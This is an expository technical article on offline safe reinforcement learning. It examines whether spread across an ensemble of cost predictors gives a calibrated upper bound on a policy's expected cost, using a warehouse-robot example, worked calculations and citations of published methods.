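# Ensemble disagreement as an upper bound on cost error

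## Predicting the cost of an untested policy from logged data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation, by collecting reward over a series of steps. Safe reinforcement learning adds a numerical cost for undesired behaviour and a budget that the expected total cost must not exceed. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the program learns only from records of past behaviour. Nobody runs the new policy in the real environment before deployment, so its cost has to be predicted.

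A common safeguard for that prediction is an ensemble, a group of models (its members) that learn the same prediction task separately. When the members' predictions are far apart, the user adds a larger margin to the predicted cost. Users usually measure this disagreement by the standard deviation of the predictions, or spread.

### A robot, a cost and a budget

For example, a robot that carries bins through a warehouse might earn reward for every delivery and incur a cost of 1 for every collision with a shelf or a cart. Its owner has logs of several thousand episodes, each one shift long, in which either an old controller or staff with a remote control drove the robot. Each row records the state of the robot and its surroundings, the action, the reward, the cost and the next state. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes DSRL, a public collection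 of datasets in the same form, with observations in place of states and two added markers for the end of an episode. The owner now has a new policy that delivers faster and wants to know whether it stays within a cost budget of 20.

The standard formal description of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it by seven items: the states $S$, the actions $A$, a transition distribution $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the chance of each next state, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution $\mu_0$ of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Constrained" means that the search for the highest expected reward covers only policies that satisfy

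$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b .$$

The policy cost $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total cost of running policy $\pi$ under the real transitions $T$, and $b$ is the budget. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an immediate collision adds 1 to the sum, and a collision a hundred steps later adds about 0.37. Benchmarks often use the undiscounted sum over an episode. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) does this on fifteen DSRL tasks, with budgets of 20 for robots running under a speed limit and 25 for navigation.

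The policy cost $J_c$ is an average, so it can be low even when a few episodes have very high costs. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) shows that a policy with zero cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of $L$ in the rest meets the budget $b$ whenever $0.05L \le b$. In the warehouse, this allows one shift in twenty to have a cost of 400. Limiting the cost of the worst shift requires a different constraint. The problem here is only to estimate $J_c$.

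### What the offline restriction takes away

With access to the warehouse, the owner could run the policy many times and average the costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, obtained their true values this way in simulation, from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The offline restriction prevents the owner from running the policy at all.

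When a policy is trained only on logged data, the learner cannot correct its errors by trying actions and observing the results, as it could in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) describes how a policy trained on a fixed batch of transitions from unknown earlier policies tends to drift towards actions whose value the model has wrongly estimated as good. Estimating what one policy would achieve from data that another policy gathered is called off-policy evaluation. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) calls off-policy evaluation procedures highly unstable and presents a practical algorithm designed to avoid them.

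The trouble arises because the new policy behaves differently from the one that produced the log. Suppose the old controller always took the wide aisle, but the new policy takes the narrow one because it saves half a minute. The log may be accurate, but it has hardly any data on the narrow aisle, where the new policy will spend much of its time. States and actions that the log rarely or never contains are called out of distribution.

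The owner could try to avoid the shift by copying the logged behaviour, but Haroon and Fleming's results show that the copied policy can exceed the budget. A policy that imitated the whole log had a cost of 106 against a budget of 20 on one running task, and about 37 against 25 on one navigation task, though on another running task it cost only 10. Imitating a selection of safer episodes worked much better and met the budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks. However, Xu and colleagues point out that discarding the unsafe episodes also discards high-reward steps that a good policy could have combined with safe ones. Haroon and Fleming also certify only the share of unsafe episodes in the training set. They report the cost of the finished policy without bounding it.

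A log can also understate danger when people intervene before an accident. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) describes data collection in which someone stops the robot whenever it gets close to an obstacle. The last recorded state then has a cost of zero, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later.

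### Why a low estimate is the dangerous one

Overestimating and underestimating a policy's cost have very different consequences. If the real cost is 15 and the estimate is 25, the owner rejects a good policy and loses some deliveries. If the real cost is 30 and the estimate is 15, the owner puts the robot on the floor and it exceeds the budget.

Low estimates also get preferential treatment from the training process, because it searches for actions that look cheap. Suppose two routes both have a true cost of 20, and the estimate for each is 15 or 25 with equal chance, independently of the other. Neither estimate has any bias. But the lower of the two is 15 in three cases out of four, so the estimate for the route that wins averages 17.5. With ten such routes it averages barely more than 15. In symbols, for estimates $Q_c$ with zero-mean noise $\epsilon$,

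$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a}\,(Q_c(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big] \le \min_{a} Q_c(s,a).$$

Gao and colleagues trace constraint violations during training to this mechanism. They compared predicted with true cost for two established safe-learning methods and found the predictions consistently and significantly too low across several environments. Their agents learned online, where new experience can still expose a bad estimate, so the bias is at least as concerning offline. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues train two reward models and use the lower prediction as a precaution against optimism, but they don't do this for cost, where the lower prediction would be the optimistic one.

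The owner wants an upper bound $U$ with $J_c(\pi) \le U$, and a rule to deploy the policy only if $U \le b$. It is easy to find a valid bound that is too loose to use. With a cost of at most 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can cost more than $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, but this bound is useless against a budget of 20. The margin added to the predicted cost has to be large where the prediction is bad and small where it is good, which is why the spread of an ensemble looks attractive.

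### How an ensemble is trained and what it predicts

The ensemble's members are usually neural networks of the same design. Each starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different random order, so the resulting networks differ somewhat but fit the log about equally well. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), an early and influential paper on the method, reports that these two sources of randomness were enough for good performance in practice.

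Another option is to vary the data each member trains on. The bootstrap draws $N$ rows with replacement from a log of $N$ rows, separately for each member. Each sample contains on average about 63% of the distinct rows, and this loss of data can hurt a large network. Hou and colleagues use a milder version for five cost predictors. At each training update, a random mask keeps each row with probability 0.8, independently for each predictor. The predictors have separate initial weights and share no parameters, but they all train on the same target values.

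The way an ensemble is trained affects what its spread can measure. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates variation due to randomness in training from variation due to which data were sampled. In its experiments, training randomness caused more of the variation, and this was the part that deep ensembles captured closely.

Each ensemble member may predict a single step of the world, taking a state and an action and returning the next state and the cost. Xue and colleagues, for example, train next-state models to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and logged next states. To estimate a policy's cost, the user simulates the policy in the model. At each step, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next state and the cost, and the user adds the cost to a running total. Each member yields its own total. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian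 World Models* (2022) illustrates this with five sampled models that simulate the same policy from the same starting state. Ma and colleagues warn that a policy within budget in the learned model may exceed it in reality, because plain simulation doesn't account for the model's error.

The alternative is to predict the whole future cost at once. A cost critic is a learned function $Q_c(s,a)$ that estimates the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Its training target, in the form Xu and colleagues give, is

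$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

Suppose a logged step had no collision, and the critic currently predicts a future cost of 8 from the next state. The target is then $0 + 0.99 \times 8 = 7.92$. The 0 was measured, but the 8 is a prediction for the action $a'$ that the new policy would take, which may be the turn into the narrow aisle that no logged episode contains. Averaging $Q_c$ over starting states and the policy's first actions gives the estimate of $J_c$. This method needs no simulation, but it trains the critic partly on its own predictions.

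In both cases the user has several estimates of one cost and needs a single cautious estimate. Users usually either add $k$ times the spread to the mean or take the highest estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) screens actions using the highest estimate from several cost critics, and describes this maximum as a heuristic.

### Ranking, size and coverage

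Researchers often call a good uncertainty estimate "calibrated". For the warehouse owner the word blurs three claims, and they need separate tests.

The weakest claim is that spread ranks cases by error, meaning that the prediction is further off where the members differ more. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, test ranking by discarding cases in order of predicted uncertainty and comparing the result with discarding them in order of true error. Only the order matters, so multiplying every spread by ten would not change the result. A good ranking is useful on its own, for example when deciding in which aisle to gather more data.

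A stronger claim is that the spread is about as large as the error. Tolloso and colleagues sort cases into fifteen groups by predicted variance and compare each group's mean variance with its mean squared error. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) describes another check, which counts how many errors fall within one standard deviation, within two, and so on. If errors follow a normal distribution, the shares should be 68% and 95%. A known weakness of this check is that a method can get a perfect score while being overconfident on half the cases and underconfident on the other half.

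Coverage is the claim that the owner needs. Imagine collecting the log afresh many times and each time repeating the whole procedure. If $D$ is the log, $\pi_D$ the policy learned from it and $U(D)$ the resulting bound, then coverage at level $1-\delta$ means

$$\Pr_D\big[J_c(\pi_D) \le U(D)\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound holds for at least 95% of such logs. From here on, "calibrated bound" means a bound that meets this condition at its stated level.

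Three invented cases show how much ranking and coverage can differ. The owner sets $k = 2$ and repeats the procedure on three logs, each of which gives a policy and a prediction.

| Log | Mean prediction | Spread | Bound (mean + 2 × spread) | Real policy cost | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | 14 | 22 | 10 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 15 | 31 | 20 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 15 | 39 | 30 |

The spread is exactly proportional to the three errors, so it ranks them correctly, but the errors still exceed their bounds by 8, 16 and 24. All three policies pass the check against a budget of 20, even though their real costs are over budget. Setting $k = 10$ would make the bound hold, but the owner would need to know the real costs to find that value.

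Even when the spread matches the average size of the errors, the bound can still fail more often than expected. Suppose that over 100 logs the spread is always 10, and the mean prediction is exactly right 84 times and 25 too low the other 16 times. The root-mean-square error is then 10, which matches the spread. The bound with $k = 2$ adds 20 to the mean prediction, so it fails for 16 logs, whereas it would fail for about 2 if the errors were normally distributed. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) makes the general point that distributions with similar variance can differ a good deal in skew and in the weight of their tails.

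In practice, too, an uncertainty estimate can rank errors well but misstate their size. Tolloso and colleagues trained ensembles of ten models to predict molecular energies and tested them on configurations with higher energies than those in training. The estimates ranked errors better than they did on familiar configurations, but their calibration error rose about fourfold under one training scheme and sevenfold under another. These figures do not show the effect of member disagreement alone, because the uncertainty measure also includes a noise term that each model learns, and molecular energies are very different from collision costs.

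Theoretical work uses "calibrated" in another sense, for an assumption in a proof. Xue and colleagues use it to mean that the true next state lies among the ensemble's predictions for every state and action, which they say is rarely true in practice. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, assume that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's error is at most $\beta$ times its stated uncertainty at all states and actions at once. They call this assumption very common in the literature. Hou and colleagues, by contrast, use the spread of their critics as a caution signal and state that it is not a guaranteed error bound.

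The owner has one log, one ensemble and a policy that will leave the familiar aisles. It is unclear how often a bound built from the ensemble's spread would equal or exceed the policy's real cost, and whether the log contains enough information to choose a margin that makes the bound hold at a stated rate.

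## Two rules for turning member predictions into an upper bound

The warehouse owner can combine the members' cost predictions by the mean-plus-k rule, which gives the upper estimate $U_k$, or by the worst-member rule, which gives $U_{\max}$. For $M$ members with predictions $q_1,\dots,q_M$, mean $\bar q$ and spread $s$, these are

$$U_k = \bar q + k\,s, \qquad U_{\max} = \max_i q_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(q_i-\bar q)^2}.$$

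The divisor $D$ is either $M$ or $M-1$. Dividing by $M$ gives the standard deviation of these particular predictions. Dividing by $M-1$ treats them as a sample from all the networks the same training procedure could have produced, and corrects the variance because a small sample understates it on average.

### Five members and a budget of 25

Suppose five members predict costs of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, and the budget is 25. The highest prediction is 24, so the policy passes under the worst-member rule.

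For the mean-plus-k rule with $k=2$, the mean is 21 and the squared deviations (9, 1, 0, 1 and 9) add up to 20. With divisor $M-1=4$, the spread is $\sqrt{5}\approx 2.24$ and the bound is 25.5, so the owner rejects the policy. With divisor $M=5$, the spread is 2 and the bound is exactly 25, so the policy passes. The result can therefore depend on which software library is used, because NumPy's standard deviation function divides by $M$ by default and PyTorch's divides by $M-1$. The choice of divisor changes the spread by 12% for five members and by 5% for ten.

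Cost critics add another choice, because a critic gives a separate prediction for each starting state. The owner can average each critic's predictions over the starting states and then apply the rule, or apply the rule at each state and then average. Applying the rule first never gives a lower result than averaging first. Suppose the robot starts equally often at the dock and at the charger. One critic predicts 10 from the dock and 30 from the charger, and another predicts the reverse. If the owner averages first, both critics give 20, so they don't disagree and both rules give 20. If the owner applies the rule at each state first, the worst-member rule gives 30, and the mean-plus-k rule gives 40 with $k=2$ and divisor $M$.

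### How far the worst member lies above the mean

The two rules are easiest to compare if the members' predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $M$ draws then lies on average $e_M\sigma$ above the mean, where

$$e_M = M\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx$$

and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. This gives 1.03 for four members, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It takes about 27 members for the average to reach 2. An owner who switches from the worst of five to the mean plus two standard deviations therefore adds a much larger margin, even though both rules sound like cautious readings of the same ensemble. The calculation only describes how members scatter around their own average, not how far that average is from the real cost.

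Without the normal assumption, Samuelson's inequality still limits how far the worst member can lie above the mean. Let $d$ be the distance from the mean to the highest prediction. The deviations of all members sum to zero, so the other $M-1$ deviations sum to $-d$. Their squares add up to the least when they are all equal, and that least value is $d^2/(M-1)$. With divisor $M$, this gives

$$M s^2 \ge d^2 + \frac{d^2}{M-1} = \frac{M}{M-1}\,d^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U_{\max} \le \bar q + \sqrt{M-1}\;s .$$

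With five members, the worst prediction can be at most two standard deviations above the mean. The predictions 20, 20, 20, 20 and 25 reach this limit. Their mean is 21 and their standard deviation is 2, as in the earlier example, but the worst prediction is now 25. So with $k=2$ and at most five members, the bound from the mean-plus-k rule is never below the bound from the worst-member rule, whichever divisor is used.

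With six or more members, the order can reverse. Suppose nine members predict 19 and a tenth predicts 27. The mean is 19.8 and the spread is 2.4, so the mean-plus-k rule gives 24.6 and the policy passes. The worst-member rule gives 27, and the owner rejects the policy. The owner can't tell from the ten predictions alone whether the high member is the only network that has learned the danger of the narrow aisle or one that trained badly.

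An unusually low prediction can make a policy fail the mean-plus-k rule even though it lowers the mean, because the standard deviation counts deviations in both directions. If nine members predict 23 and one predicts 13, the highest prediction is 23 and the policy passes under the worst-member rule. The mean is 22 and the standard deviation is 3, so the mean-plus-k rule gives 28 and the policy fails.

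Adding a member to the ensemble can never lower the worst-member bound. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, this bound grows without limit, but slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{2\ln M}$. The mean-plus-k bound instead settles at a fixed value, and it can fall along the way. For example, if a sixth member joins the original five and predicts 21, the worst-member bound stays at 24, but the spread with divisor $M-1$ drops from 2.24 to 2. This lowers the mean-plus-k bound from 25.5 to 25, so the previously rejected policy now passes.

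So under the worst-member rule, $M$ sets both the level of caution and the quality of the average. Under the mean-plus-k rule, $k$ sets the caution, and adding members mainly makes the spread more reliable. The spread is unreliable in small ensembles. If the owner repeatedly retrained five members whose predictions were normally distributed, the measured spread with divisor $M-1$ would average $0.94\sigma$ and typically vary by about a third from one set of five to the next.

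### Mean plus two standard deviations in an offline method

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, apply the mean-plus-k rule to cost critics trained only on logged data. Their method first trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to imitate the logged behaviour, and then keeps the new policy close to that imitation. They train four cost critics $Q_c^1,\dots,Q_c^4$ and define an upper estimate for every state and action:

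$$Q_c^{\mathrm{UCB}}(s,a) = \bar Q_c(s,a) + k\cdot \mathrm{Std}_i\big(Q_c^i(s,a)\big), \qquad k = 2 .$$

UCB stands for upper confidence bound, a term from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In those problems, a high upper bound on payoff is a reason to try an uncertain option, but here the bound is on cost, so a high value is a reason to avoid the option.

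To judge a policy, they apply the rule at each state, then average the resulting estimates over states and the policy's actions. In the offline version, they sample states from the log and assume that their distribution is close enough to the target distribution. The estimate therefore uses the spread at logged states, but for the new policy's actions.

They also convert the critics' discounted values into a cost per episode by multiplying by $(1-\gamma)L$, where $L$ is the episode length. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the factor is 10. Their main results use a limit of 10 per episode, which corresponds to a critic value of 1, so a critic that is too low by 0.5 underestimates the episode cost by 5, half the limit.

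The algorithm compares the bound with the budget during training to decide what to optimize, not as a final check before deployment. If the bound is below the budget minus a slack, the algorithm improves reward only. If the bound is above the budget plus the slack, it reduces cost only. In between, it combines the reward and cost gradients after removing any part of each that conflicts with the other. The slack starts at 20% of the budget and shrinks to zero. With a budget of 25, the middle range would at first run from 20 to 30, so the algorithm would treat bounds of 25.5 and 25.0 the same way. Once the slack reaches zero, a bound of 25.5 would make it reduce cost only, while a bound of 25.0 would not, so the divisor matters again.

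Guo and colleagues describe $k$ as a scaling factor that controls the confidence level, but they don't say what level $k=2$ gives. They vary the cost limit and the strength of the pull towards logged behaviour, but keep $k$ and the number of critics fixed. They also don't say whether they calculate the standard deviation with divisor $M$ or $M-1$, which changes it by 15% for four critics. With either divisor, their bound is never lower than the highest of the four critics' predictions. By Samuelson's inequality, that prediction is at most 1.73 standard deviations above the mean with divisor $M$, and at most 1.5 with $M-1$, both less than $k=2$.

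The finished policies stayed within the limit on all four simulated running tasks in the main comparison, with costs between 0% and 89% of that limit. This is weak evidence that the ensemble margin works, because other parts of the method could also keep costs low. The critics' training loss already pushes up the predicted cost of the policy's actions, and the policy stays near logged behaviour. The paper doesn't test a version without the margin.

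### The highest of four critics

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* uses the worst-member rule to screen individual actions. In-context reinforcement learning trains a policy that adapts to a new task using the history of its recent episodes, without changing its weights. Training collects new experience in simulated tasks, so it is not offline, but the critics face a similar difficulty when test tasks differ from training tasks.

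At each step, the shield subtracts the costs so far from the budget. Four cost critics then predict the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest prediction. If that prediction exceeds the remaining budget by $x$, the shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$ before it draws an action. For example, suppose that 5 units of budget remain and the critics predict 3, 4, 4 and 7 for an action. The highest prediction exceeds the remaining budget by 2, so the shield cuts the action's weight to about 14% of its original value. Using the mean, 4.5, would leave the weight unchanged.

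In the implementation, however, the shield first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment. A factor of 1.25 raises the budget to 6.25, and the weight falls only to 47%. A factor of 1.5 raises the budget to 7.5, and the action gets no penalty. This multiplication removes part of the caution gained by taking the maximum. The paper's theoretical analysis uses the unmultiplied budget.

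The critics' training uses a milder maximum. For each training target, the algorithm draws two of the four critics with replacement, averages each one's prediction over the policy's next actions, and takes the higher average. With probability 1/4 it draws the same critic twice, so the maximum has no effect. If the critics' predictions are normally distributed, this maximum exceeds the mean by an average of $0.75 \times 0.56\sigma \approx 0.42\sigma$, compared with $1.03\sigma$ for the maximum of all four. But the critics learn from targets that include this excess, so later targets build on it.

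The paper tests this heuristic with a consistency check. A critic passes on a transition if its prediction for the current action is at least the observed cost plus the discounted lowest prediction among the candidate actions at the next step. The shortfall is the amount by which it fails, or zero if it passes. The table compares the mean of the four critics with their maximum.

| Environment | Transitions that pass, mean | Transitions that pass, maximum | Average shortfall, mean | Average shortfall, maximum |
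|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid world) | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point (navigation) | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car (navigation) | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant (running) | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

The maximum does better in three environments and worse in two. It can do worse because it raises the predictions on both sides of the comparison. Suppose two critics predict 10 and 12 now, and 8 and 13 for the only candidate action at the next step, and the step itself has zero cost. The mean passes the check because 11 is more than 10.5, but the maximum fails because 12 is less than 13. Although the maximum is meant as a safeguard, it can introduce an inconsistency when the critics disagree more at the next step than at the current one. The check also compares predictions mostly with other predictions,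 so a high pass rate doesn't show that the critics' predictions are close to the real cost.

The paper uses $M = 4$ critics throughout and tests smaller numbers in DarkRoom. The average cost there was 1.24 with one critic, 1.36 with two and 0.92 with four. For a fixed set of predictions, a larger $M$ can only raise the bound, but in this experiment $M$ also changed the training targets and therefore the critics and the policy. The standard errors, between 0.03 and 0.05, come from repeated evaluation episodes and may not reflect variation between training runs. A single critic provides no disagreement to use, but its average cost was still lower than the unshielded baseline's 1.66. More than half of the four-critic version's improvement over that baseline was therefore achieved without an ensemble of cost critics.

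### Disagreement and predicted noise

The margin can be based on something other than the standard deviation of cost predictions. Methods that model the environment step by step often train each member to output a normal distribution for the next state and reward. The mean is the member's prediction, and the noise level estimates how far the outcome will scatter around it. Members can agree or disagree about the mean whether they each predict a little noise or a lot.

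Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect the measures that such methods use. MOReL, an offline method from 2020, uses the largest pairwise difference, $\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert$, where $\mu_i$ is member $i$'s predicted mean. For a single cost this is just the highest prediction minus the lowest. What they call the ensemble standard deviation is the square root of

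$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is member $i$'s predicted noise level. Only the right-hand term measures disagreement between the means, so the total stays above zero when all members predict the same mean.

MOPO, another offline method, uses no difference between members at all. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, compute a penalised reward

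$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda \max_i \lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F ,$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\Sigma_i$ is the noise that member $i$ predicts, and the norm condenses it into one number. For a cost, the user would add the penalty instead of subtracting it. They describe the quantity as "the maximum standard deviation of the learned models in the ensemble", which is easy to misread as the standard deviation across the models. It is the largest noise level that any single member predicts.

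The five-member example shows the difference. Suppose the members again predict mean costs of 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24, and each also predicts a noise level of 3. The table uses divisor $M$.

| Measure | Value in the example | Value if all five means were 21 | Effect of adding members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | 2 | 0 | Settles at a fixed value and can fall on the way |
| Largest pairwise difference | 6 | 0 | Never falls; for normal members it averages 2.33σ with five and 3.08σ with ten |
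| Ensemble standard deviation, noise included | 3.6 | 3 | Settles at a fixed value and can fall on the way |
| Largest predicted noise level | 3 | 3 | Never falls, but stays flat if all members predict the same noise |

The largest noise level predicted by any member can still contain some information about model error. A deterministic simulator has no real noise, so the noise a member predicts mostly reflects how badly its own means fitted the training data. But a single model also predicts a noise level, and extra members only add chances for one of them to predict a higher one.

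Lu and colleagues also list two measures that depend on both means and noise levels. One draws a next state from a single member and takes the variance of its log-likelihood across all members. The other picks a member at random and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much its predicted distribution differs from the combined prediction of the rest. Adding members makes the comparison group more stable, but both measures still vary with the random draw.

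The usual ensemble sizes have little justification. MBPO, the online method on which MOPO builds, trains seven models and keeps the five that predict held-out data best. Lu and colleagues point out that the reason for these numbers is not discussed, although later work widely adopted them. When a user takes the maximum over the members, the ensemble size affects how cautious the estimate is, so following the convention also sets the level of caution.

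Choosing the multiplier $\lambda$ well, like choosing $k$, requires knowing the true error. Yu and colleagues prove their guarantee for a penalty at least as large as the model error at every state and action, but acknowledge that the largest noise level has no such guarantee. They therefore leave $\lambda$ to the user, and advise a larger value if the noise level underestimates the true error and a smaller one if it greatly overestimates it.

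## Carrying the margin through many steps

Both rules give a margin for a single prediction, but a policy cost is a sum over hundreds of steps, so small errors at each step can add up to a large error in the total. The user can add the margin at every simulated step, at every update of a cost critic, or once to the final policy cost. The same ensemble can give very different bounds depending on that choice.

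### From one-step errors to the policy cost

Suppose the owner simulates the new policy in a learned model with transitions $\hat T$ and estimates its cost as $\hat J_c(\pi)$. The real cost is $J_c(\pi)$, and $V(s)$ is the real expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards. For simplicity, assume the owner knows the cost of every state and action, so the model can only be wrong about the next state.

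To connect the two policy costs, imagine runs that start in the model and then switch to the real warehouse. Let $W_j$ be the expected cost when the model supplies the first $j$ transitions and the warehouse supplies the rest. Then $W_0$ is the real policy cost, and $W_j$ approaches the simulated one as $j$ grows. The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition. Both reach a state $s_j$ and an action $a_j$ through the model. One then takes its next state from the warehouse and the other from the model, and both continue in the warehouse. This gives

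$$W_j - W_{j+1} = \gamma^{\,j+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s_j,a_j)}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s_j,a_j)}V(s')\Big].$$

Adding up these differences cancels every intermediate $W_j$ and leaves the cost simulation lemma:

$$J_c(\pi) - \hat J_c(\pi) = \gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s_t,a_t)}V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s_t,a_t)}V(s')\Big].$$

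Yu and colleagues give the same equality for rewards, and Ma and colleagues adapt it to costs. The states and actions in the sum come from the model, so the owner can generate them. But the owner doesn't know $V$, which determines how much each wrong transition matters. If the model also predicts the cost of each step, its prediction error adds a second term at every step.

A bound on the largest possible future cost can replace $V$. The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

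$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-Q(s')| .$$

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With a cost between 0 and 1 per step, $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so a one-step distance of $\varepsilon$ changes the expected future cost by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action, then

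$$|J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the estimated policy cost can be off by up to 9.9 on a scale that ends at 100. That error is nearly half of the owner's budget of 20.

Errors of nearly this size can happen. Suppose that at each step the real robot has a 0.001 chance of getting stuck against a shelf and incurring a cost of 1 at every step from then on, and the model omits this possibility. The simulated cost is 0 and the real cost is 9.0. If the robot instead bumps the shelf once, at a cost of 1, and drives on, the real cost is only 0.1. The one-step distance is 0.001 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by measuring one-step error alone.

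### A penalty that makes the bound valid

Now suppose the owner has a penalty $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a))$ at every state and action. This makes it an admissible penalty. With $\beta = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the lemma gives

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \hat J_c(\pi) + \gamma\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\sum_t\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t,a_t) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\sum_t \gamma^t\big[c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\beta\,u(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

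where $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t,a_t)$ is short for the distance between $\hat T$ and $T$ at that state and action.

The right-hand side is the cost of simulating the policy in the model, with a penalty of $\gamma\beta u$ added at every step. If this penalised cost is within the budget, so is the real cost. The condition on $u$ covers all states and actions at once, so the bound holds for every policy, including one that a search picked for its low predicted cost.

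In practice, methods such as MOPO replace $\gamma\beta u$ in the second inequality with a multiple of the members' spread or of their predicted noise. The first inequality still holds, but the second now needs evidence that this substitute is at least as large as the model's error everywhere the simulation goes, including the narrow aisle.

Recent work makes the same substitution. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) calls the ensemble variance a "practical surrogate" for the theoretical penalty, and points out that this variance mixes real randomness in the environment with uncertainty about the model. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, and notes that such penalties need carefully tuned coefficients.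 Tuning a coefficient for good performance doesn't prove that the penalty bounds model error.

One way to keep the bound valid is to stop relying on the uncertainty estimate far from the data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in its theoretical analysis of rewards. Inside the trusted region, the penalty is a multiple of an uncertainty estimate. Outside it, the penalty is the largest value any policy could have. No error can exceed that amount, so the penalty is valid there without any evidence. The warehouse equivalent would be a penalty of 100 for entering the narrow aisle. The owner could trust the bound, but it would rule out almost any policy likely to use the aisle.

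### How much data a proved penalty needs

Ma and colleagues prove an admissible penalty for tabular problems, which have a finite number of states and actions and in which the model is a table of observed frequencies. If the log contains $n(s,a)$ visits to a state-action pair, the penalty is

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\delta}} .$$

Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any policy within budget under the penalised cost is also within budget in reality. The penalty depends only on how often the log contains each pair, so it requires no ensemble.

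A small warehouse with 64 positions and four directions of movement has 256 position-direction pairs. With 100 visits to each pair and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 9.93 and the penalty is $\sqrt{0.08 \times 9.93} \approx 0.89$. The largest possible distance is 1, so the logged data rule out very little.

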